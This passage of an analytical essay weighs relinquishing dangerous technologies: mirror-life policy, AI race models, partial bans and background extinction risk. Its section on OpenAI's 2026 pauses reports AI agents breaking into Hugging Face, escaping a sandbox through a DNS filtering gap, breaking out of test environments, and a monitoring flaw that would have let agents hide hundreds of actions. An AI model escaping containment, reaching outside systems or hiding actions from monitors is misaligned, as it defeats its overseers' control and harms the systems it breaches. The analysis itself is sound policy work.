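Official restrictions have come slowly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts. In its brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can build a mirror organism.

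The United States went further in July 2026, when its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work that arises unexpectedly can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But according to the policy, only new legislation could cover all American research, including privately funded work. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet banned mirror-organism research by law and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

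Scientists also disagree about where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. Some would ban making a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell, while others want one for manufacturing drugs. Sebastian Oehm, whose company studies mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that setting the limit just short of disaster would be too late, because even a small breach of that limit would put the world at risk. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and to common antibiotics whose effects do not depend on molecular handedness.

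No research group is known to be building a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded work toward one, some of it as recently as 2019. That is encouraging, but nobody could build one yet even if they wanted to. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might succeed in ten to thirty years. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some scientists may try despite the danger, that there would be few reliable early signs, and that containment might become impossible once one succeeds.

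### How AI and nanotechnology compare

Restraining a technology is easier when it offers little benefit, when outsiders can see who is working on it, and when few people can afford to develop it. Restraint can be less strict when one violator can do only limited harm. The entries below are rough judgments, and those for molecular nanotechnology describe a technology that does not yet exist.

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility | Cost of entry | Harm one violator can do |
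|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Uncertain | High, but years away | Low | Low | Feared to be large, later judged small for most experiments |
| Biological weapons | Moderate, because they are hard to control | None | Low, because they use ordinary laboratory equipment | Moderate | Very large |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Little, apart from related work on nuclear power | Fairly high | Very high | Very large |
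| Human cloning and heritable editing | Little | Modest | Low until someone announces a birth | Fairly low | Mostly limited to the children and their descendants |
| Mirror bacteria | Little, because they would also threaten the attacker | Little | Low | High now, but likely to fall | Possibly global |
| Advanced AI | Very high | Very high | High for large data centers, low for software | Very high at the frontier, but falling for any given capability | Possibly global for a superintelligence |
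| Molecular nanotechnology | Potentially very high | Potentially very high | Probably low | Unknown now, perhaps low once assemblers exist | Possibly global for a replicator |

AI has the military appeal of nuclear weapons and far greater commercial appeal, a combination unique among the technologies in the table. The main advantage for enforcing limits on AI is that inspectors could count the specialized chips in large data centers. Nuclear inspectors have a similar advantage, but Korzekwa notes that doing as well as nuclear regulators would not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

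The conditions that favored restraint in Maas's cases are also weak or missing in AI. Governments found it easier to drop projects that would produce nothing useful until the end of a long and uncertain development process, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI companies earn money from each new model, and many compete to build the next one. Molecular nanotechnology fits the first condition much better, since the experiments in Ottawa are a long way from a useful product. Support for it could fade without a ban, but that would change as soon as someone built a working assembler.

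One laboratory could do similar harm with mirror bacteria or a replicator, but mirror bacteria are much easier to give up because they don't exist and seem to offer almost no benefit. Nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, already existed when experts warned about them, and they gave their owners a strategic advantage.

Grace and Yudkowsky would put superintelligence in the same category. Its makers have no more reason to build it than to build mirror bacteria if it would probably kill them along with everyone else. The argument is sound for people who already believe in the danger. But a government that thinks it can control a superintelligence will see it as closer to the atomic bomb. Companies also already profit from the weaker systems that lead toward it. Mirror biology has a natural gap between useful molecules and dangerous organisms, but AI developers have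 found no such gap between useful and dangerous models.

### What the record leaves out

Technologies that people abandon early leave few traces. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but Teller's far larger design is little known, and many ideas were abandoned before anyone drew up plans that a historian could find. Maas adds that people who do come across an abandoned project tend to assume it would never have worked. Both effects make restraint look rarer than it was.

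Technical difficulty can also be mistaken for restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology among plausible cases that the group has not investigated. Scientists and governments may have held it back, or assemblers may not exist because nobody knows how to make one.

Secret violations distort the record the other way, making bans look more successful than they were. The Soviet biological weapons program ran for about fourteen years under the Biological Weapons Convention before a defector revealed its scale. It took a war to expose Iraq's program, and He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos, wanted publicity. A more careful and luckier violator would be missing from the record.

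A quiet decade is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some government is secretly breaking a treaty, and that each year a violator runs a 5 percent risk of exposure. A real violator would have about a 60 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. If those years pass without a scandal, the chance that someone is cheating falls only to about 13 percent:

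0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

These numbers are invented, but the problem is worse for technologies that are harder to detect, so it would be most serious for nanotechnology and for AI research that needs few chips.

### Delay, slower spread and prevention

People have sometimes stopped or slowed useful technologies. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research within months of recognizing a possible danger, most nuclear weapons programs ended without producing an arsenal, and public opposition has held back nuclear power for decades in some countries. A delay that long could matter a great deal if people used it to make AI safer.

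It is much harder to find a case where a valuable capability was prevented completely and permanently. Human cloning comes closest among these cases, but its value is modest, and a ban that has lasted thirty years may not be permanent. Mirror life may become a better example if the restraint continues once someone can build it. For now, the historical record supports a moratorium or a slowdown much better than permanent relinquishment, and supporters of a complete ban on AI have to explain why it would succeed when the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons only partly succeeded.

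## What happens if only some researchers stop

People who take the danger seriously would be the most likely to obey a voluntary or poorly enforced ban, which would leave the work to those who are careless, skeptical or hostile. This is the selection argument against a partial ban. Suppose a careful laboratory and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if the careful one wins and 60 percent if the reckless one does. The overall risk is then 45 percent. If the careful laboratory drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 60 percent. Under the break-even model, a partial ban would then be worse than no ban.

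### More's reply to Joy

The philosopher Max More made this argument against Joy in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published a month after Joy's essay. More put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. He thought partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely by "disarming the responsible" and leaving the technologies to people full of hatred and authoritarian ambition. He accepted fine-grained rules to protect against accidents but expected less careful developers to ignore them. He concluded that open societies should speed up their research so that they would know enough to defend themselves.

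Max More compared unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. The comparison fits nanotechnology better than superintelligence. Studying replicators would help a country stop an enemy's replicators, but a country couldn't use a superintelligence that nobody can control as a weapon. More also found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's chances.

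American officials now apply the same reasoning to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, as Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later that month President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

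Individual researchers face a similar choice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that people might not be able to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but said he believed the company was trying its best. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears resigned, their work would pass to colleagues who worried less.

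### A model of the race

Competition can make careful people cut corners, but the selection argument depends on carefulness being a fixed trait. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how competition leads to corner-cutting in *Racing to the precipice*.

In one model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

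Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose Team A has a skill of 0.8 and Team B a skill of 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, B could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. B would do so because winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to it, while a safe win by A is worth only 0.5. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6, where B no longer gains by overtaking. B would then have to drop to 0.3 to draw level, so winning would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth the same, because it gives B a 60 percent chance of getting 0.5.

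A wins this race with a 40 percent risk of disaster. At full enmity, it would have to cut its safety to 0.3, and the risk would rise to 70 percent. In general, when everyone's skill is public, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a large lead can therefore be more careful and still win, so in this model Trump's reason for not slowing down would be a reason the United States could slow down.

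The calculation is different if no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than an equally safe rival's victory. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en)

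or at complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because cutting corners matters less when skill varies widely.

The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1, the value at which dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the least skill to the most.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
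|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own skill. In that case, the less skilled teams take the most risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

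Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is always safest for teams to be ignorant of capabilities. This is a problem for supporters of a ban, because teams can learn how close their rivals are from inspections and published capability figures. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement. Such an agreement could remove the competitive pressure altogether.

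### When one team leaves

Whether one team's withdrawal helps depends on its place in the race. These are the risks for two sets of three teams at full enmity, when everyone knows everyone's skill:

| Skill of the three teams | Nobody leaves | The leader leaves | The second team leaves | The third team leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 | 70% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 | 90% | 50% | 40% | 90% |

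In the first row, the leading team is far enough ahead to take some precautions. If it withdraws, the two remaining teams are closely matched and take almost none. In the second row, competition between the top two teams makes both reckless, and either can reduce the risk by dropping out. The third team's departure changes nothing in either case.

All these teams would take full precautions if they had no rivals, but the selection argument is about people who wouldn't. Suppose that in the two-team example, Team B doesn't believe in the danger and never takes any precautions. Team A can still win with a safety of just under 0.3, which keeps the risk at about 70 percent. If A drops out, B wins and disaster is certain. But if B was skipping precautions only to keep up with A, B would take full precautions once A left, and the risk would fall to zero.

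Much therefore depends on why the remaining laboratories are reckless. Some evidence suggests that competition is responsible. Curi and colleagues report that AI executives and researchers increasingly describe a race they cannot safely slow on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. But it suits executives to blame their competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

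### Grace's reply

The race model leaves out the option of not building AI. Grace argues that people who fear losing an arms race often misjudge the situation they are in, because the AI may kill the winner too.

Grace compares three games, each with two players who choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In what she calls the "suicide race", if either player builds, both lose everything. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building destroys everything with a probability of 50 percent, and otherwise the arms race goes on as usual. Her rules give one player these average payoffs:

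| Chance that building destroys everything | You build, rival builds | You hold back, rival builds | You build, rival holds back | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race and holding back is the better choice in the suicide race. At 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so both could hold back without either having a reason to cheat.

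Under the same rules, the type of game depends on p, the chance of destruction. Building alone yields 9 − 20p, which is negative when p is above 45 percent. Joining a rival who is already building yields −1 − 10p, which is better than holding back when p is below 90 percent. Between those two values, a player should build only if the rival does.

That range depends on how bad it is to lose. With Grace's numbers, defeat is as bad as extinction, as it is under full enmity in the race model. If defeat meant a loss of two units instead of ten, joining a race would make sense only when p was below 50 percent. The range also depends on a second builder adding no danger. If each builder ran a separate risk of destroying everything, the original limit of 90 percent would fall to about 68 percent.

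The reply is weaker when the players disagree about the danger. Suppose one government puts the risk at 60 percent and its rival puts it at 10 percent. The rival will build the technology regardless of what the first government does. By its own estimate, the first government should then build it too, even though it would have preferred that nobody did. It would do more good by convincing its rival of the danger than by overtaking it. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree.

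A team that leaves the race can also keep working on safety. Grace built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into capability and would use a victory somewhat less wisely than the first side would. If the first side worked only on safety, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work would carry over to the rival. In the model, this is still the first side's best choice. Grace admits that her models are flawed and that their results change with the numbers. For example, if the rival ignored the safety work, most of the benefit would disappear.

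### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own research twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to stop. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which to restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. Other research and product work continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

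OpenAI's second pause began with an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

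OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after barring internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI decided not to restart the run that had caused the incident and planned a new one with stronger alignment measures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

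Outsiders could check only some of this. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

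Rivals continued to release models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18. But companies prepare releases well in advance, so these releases probably had little to do with OpenAI's pause. At least one competitor may have slowed down too. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training after its own models broke out of test environments.

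The September pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop its most important research without a law or an agreement, which counts against the claim that any pause is impossible. But it lasted eleven days at most, and its condition for restarting was fairly easy to meet. OpenAI had to close a known gap and test its defenses, not show that a superintelligence would be safe. Its products kept earning money, and its employees and investors could expect the research to resume soon. A company that is several months ahead will not lose its lead by pausing for eleven days, but it might if it paused for two years, and its best researchers could leave for companies that were still training models.

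The first pause also failed to prevent the second incident. In August OpenAI described new controls designed to stop a single breach from giving an agent internet access. About a month later, an agent got out through the DNS gap. The monitoring worked better, raising an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报. A short pause may give engineers time to fix known faults, but finding the others takes longer.

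### When a partial halt lowers the risk

In the opening example, the careful laboratory's departure raised the risk from 45 to 60 percent because the reckless one carried on as before. If the reckless laboratory became more careful once it had no rival to beat, and cut its own risk below 45 percent, the departure would make everyone safer. This is more likely if the reckless laboratory was skipping precautions only because of the race, if the laboratory that left was a close competitor, and if no third laboratory is about to catch up.

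A leader with careless rivals close behind has a stronger case for staying in the race and slowing down by less than its lead, much as Drexler recommended. It can also offer to stop if the others do, which is worthwhile when each side would rather hold back as long as its rival does, but both need a way to check that the other has stopped. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might slow down and hoped to coordinate with other laboratories, though antitrust law could get in the way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed safety thresholds for all laboratories without specifying the first one.

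The selection argument, that a partial halt leaves research to less careful developers, is strongest against appeals to conscience, because only conscientious people respond to them. A national law binds careful and careless companies alike, so the problem remains only in other countries. Controls on AI chips go further, since a developer who can't get enough chips has to stop, whatever it believes about the danger. These controls would make a partial halt much safer if they stopped reckless developers as well as careful ones.

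Nanotechnology has no equivalent of the AI chip, so a partial halt there would rely much more on voluntary compliance. The halt would be less dangerous if it covered only destructive replicators and those who complied kept developing defenses.

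## How safe would humanity be without them?

Even if every laboratory obeyed a ban, humanity would still face nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, asteroids and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Premise 3 is that humanity's prospects in that world are good. That depends on how large the remaining risk is each year, how long the ban lasts, and whether people could reduce the risk without the banned technologies.

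### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next thousand years than in the next ten, unless someone learns to deflect it. Humanity runs a transition risk once, when it passes from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total risk would jump when someone created the first superintelligence and would then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent any others.

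A ban on superintelligence avoids the jump but leaves humanity exposed to state risks for longer. If the yearly risk is b and never changes, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity faces a total background risk of about 1 percent over a ten-year moratorium. That is a small risk to accept if the moratorium greatly reduces a transition risk of 10 or 20 percent. But under a permanent ban, the total background risk keeps rising. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* draws the extreme conclusion that if the yearly risk never falls below some minimum, extinction is eventually certain, and people should at some point switch on a superintelligence however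 dangerous it is.

That argument assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the background risk and that nothing else could. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 13 percent. Premise 3 could then be true even for a permanent ban.

### The risk from nature

Natural hazards are unlikely to drive humanity extinct within the next few centuries. The risk can't be calculated from past frequency, because humanity has never gone extinct, and a list of known hazards might miss some. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) therefore estimated how high the yearly risk from all natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years.

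If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant, r, the chance of surviving t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. A longer record of survival gives a tighter upper limit on the risk.

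| Starting point | Years survived | Risk is probably below | Risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7 percent over a century, and 1 in 870,000 comes to about 0.01 percent.

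Survivorship bias could make this calculation too optimistic. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can do it, so a long history might reflect luck and not safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built four models to test how much this matters. In the simplest, a species has the same chance of developing science every year, and the bias weakens the near-certain limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, however slowly science tends to develop. To see why, suppose natural disasters usually killed such a species within about a thousand years, while science took a million years on average. The few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, so their scientists would typically look back on about a thousand years of history, whereas human scientists look back on at least 200,000.

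The objection holds if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, every scientist would find at least that much human history behind them, however dangerous the world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible because human culture developed at very different speeds in different places. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

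Other evidence is consistent with these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometers wide hit the Earth about once in six million years. Some supervolcanoes may erupt as often as every 17,000 years, but humanity survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

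These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. A new disease can now travel by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) repeats Baum's caution that the early human record provides little evidence of how natural disasters would affect today's more fragile civilization. However, modern conditions would have to make natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous for it to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000.

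The record doesn't reflect the risk from weapons that earlier people didn't have. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, well above the near-certain upper limit on natural risk. Most of the background risk therefore probably comes from people.

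### What remains after removing AI and nanotechnology

Estimates of human-caused risk rely heavily on judgment. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reports an informal questionnaire at a conference in Oxford, in which the median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out before 2100 was 19 percent. The medians for particular causes were 5 percent for superintelligent AI, 5 percent for nanotechnology weapons, 4 percent for all wars, 2 percent for an engineered pandemic and 0.5 percent for a nanotechnology accident. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

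In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked on the study of natural extinction, put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. That includes one in ten from AI with goals that conflict with humanity's and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He put the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. Ord meant these figures to show only the right order of magnitude, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* warns that readers may still anchor on them too strongly.

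In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared the forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates did not move much closer together.

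Dividing the chance of surviving everything by the chance of surviving one cause gives a rough estimate of the chance of survival without that cause. With Ord's figures, this is (5/6)/(9/10), or about 0.93, which leaves a risk of about 7 percent. The last column of the table shows the result if the remaining yearly risk stayed constant for a thousand years.

| Estimate | Total risk | Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | What remains | The same yearly risk for 1,000 years |
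|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 5.5% | About 10% | About 67% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 17% | 10% | Not listed separately | About 7% | About 54% |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | Not listed separately | About 3% | About 33% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | Not listed separately | About 0.6% | About 8% |

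This method is only a rough guide. In the Oxford survey, the remaining named causes add up to about 6 percent, not 10. Risks that the questionnaire did not list may explain some of the difference, but medians from separate questions also need not add up to the median total. The categories also overlap. An army could use nanotechnology weapons in a war, so removing nanotechnology should also lower the figure for war.

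The method also treats the causes as independent. Banning AI could lower the risk from pandemics, because AI could help terrorists design a virus, but it could also raise that risk, because a successful superintelligence might prevent pandemics. A forecaster who thinks other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and expects a superintelligence to end them in fifty years, would put the century's background risk at about 5 percent. Without the superintelligence, that risk would be 9.5 percent.

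The figures for AI may also be out of date. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The superforecasters' errors are a reason to give less weight to their 0.38 percent estimate, although someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about its danger. The errors are little evidence of how well they judged nuclear war or disease.

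More recent work has not settled the size of the background risk. In their 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider natural extinction extremely unlikely but find it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone. They think the greatest risks may come from technologies that nobody has developed yet. Many recent estimates cover only the risk from AI, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade, so they don't measure how safe the world would be without it.

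### The pessimistic case

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes an unusually gloomy 2023 estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander. He thought AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world. Without AI, he thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He considered synthetic biology the most likely cause of death. If people avoided that, he expected economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates to impoverish the world.

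If the risk without AI were 50 percent and the risk with it were 20 percent, even a perfectly enforced ban would make things worse. But Alexander's two figures measure different things. The 50 percent includes a world in a condition like Venezuela's after its economic collapse, which would be a disaster but not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because a country can recover from economic collapse. Only the part that covers extinction or permanent collapse belongs in the comparison, and he did not say how large that part was. He also thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

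Engineered pandemics are the strongest part of his case. Biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use, which may eventually give small groups the destructive power that Joy feared. Few groups want to kill everyone, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax weapons and carried out deadly nerve gas attacks. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two ways a pandemic could bring down civilization. In one, a disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the other, a virus infects most of humanity before anyone shows symptoms.

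Killing everyone would be much harder than causing a collapse. A disease would have to reach isolated communities and leave too few survivors to rebuild a population. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote that an engineered organism was extremely unlikely to be the main cause of extinction, and Thorstad has criticized Ord's estimate of one in thirty as too high. Mirror bacteria, if anyone built them, would be a more plausible cause of extinction because they might infect crops as well as people.

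Nuclear war is more likely to kill billions of people than to kill everyone. One team of researchers estimates that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Another team expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. The world's arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, but relations between the nuclear powers have worsened. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord said that the risk of nuclear war had risen since he wrote his book, while the risk from climate change had fallen.

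A war or pandemic that left survivors could still make the next disaster harder to handle. A ruined civilization might be unable to make vaccines or deflect an asteroid. This is a reason to think that adding up the risks from single causes underestimates the total risk, though extinction remains difficult even when several disasters strike at once.

Bostrom, who once supported a temporary moratorium on assemblers, now puts more emphasis on the danger of going without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but the chance of a fatal heart attack grows the longer the patient waits. Bostrom expects the existing risk to rise as other powerful technologies arrive, and thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could help prevent wars and counter new biological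 weapons.

The analogy depends on humanity's condition being as bad as the patient's. Bostrom's patient will die within months without the operation, whereas most of the estimates above give humanity at least a 90 percent chance of surviving the century without superintelligence. The comparison works better for individuals, all of whom will die eventually, than for the species. Bostrom explicitly limits his paper to the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work.

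### A model in which stopping is dangerous

If the yearly risk is fixed, stagnation looks dangerous, but faster technological progress could raise that risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled both effects in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of a catastrophe caused by people. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the risk eventually falls toward zero. If it does, faster progress lowers the total risk by getting people through the dangerous levels sooner.

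For example, suppose humanity spends a hundred years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, then a hundred years at 0.2 percent, and then reaches a level with no risk. The total risk is about 26 percent. If humanity moves through the two dangerous levels twice as fast, the total is about 14 percent. If it stops at the first level, it avoids the more dangerous one, and its total risk stays below 26 percent for about 300 years. After that, stopping is the more dangerous choice, and the total keeps rising toward 100 percent.

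The simple model does not explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that people can afford more safety as they get richer. In their fuller model, A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by monitoring for pandemics or banning a dangerous way of making something. The yearly risk is

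δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are constants. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if x stays the same. But if people keep their old standard of living and spend all the extra wealth on safety, x falls by half. The risk is then 2 × (1/2)², or half what it was before.

At first, people in the model are poor enough to want every gain in consumption, and the risk rises. Later, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as people get richer. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe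 of its own making. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* argues that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about safety, and that stopping would keep it at that stage. The abstract of the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

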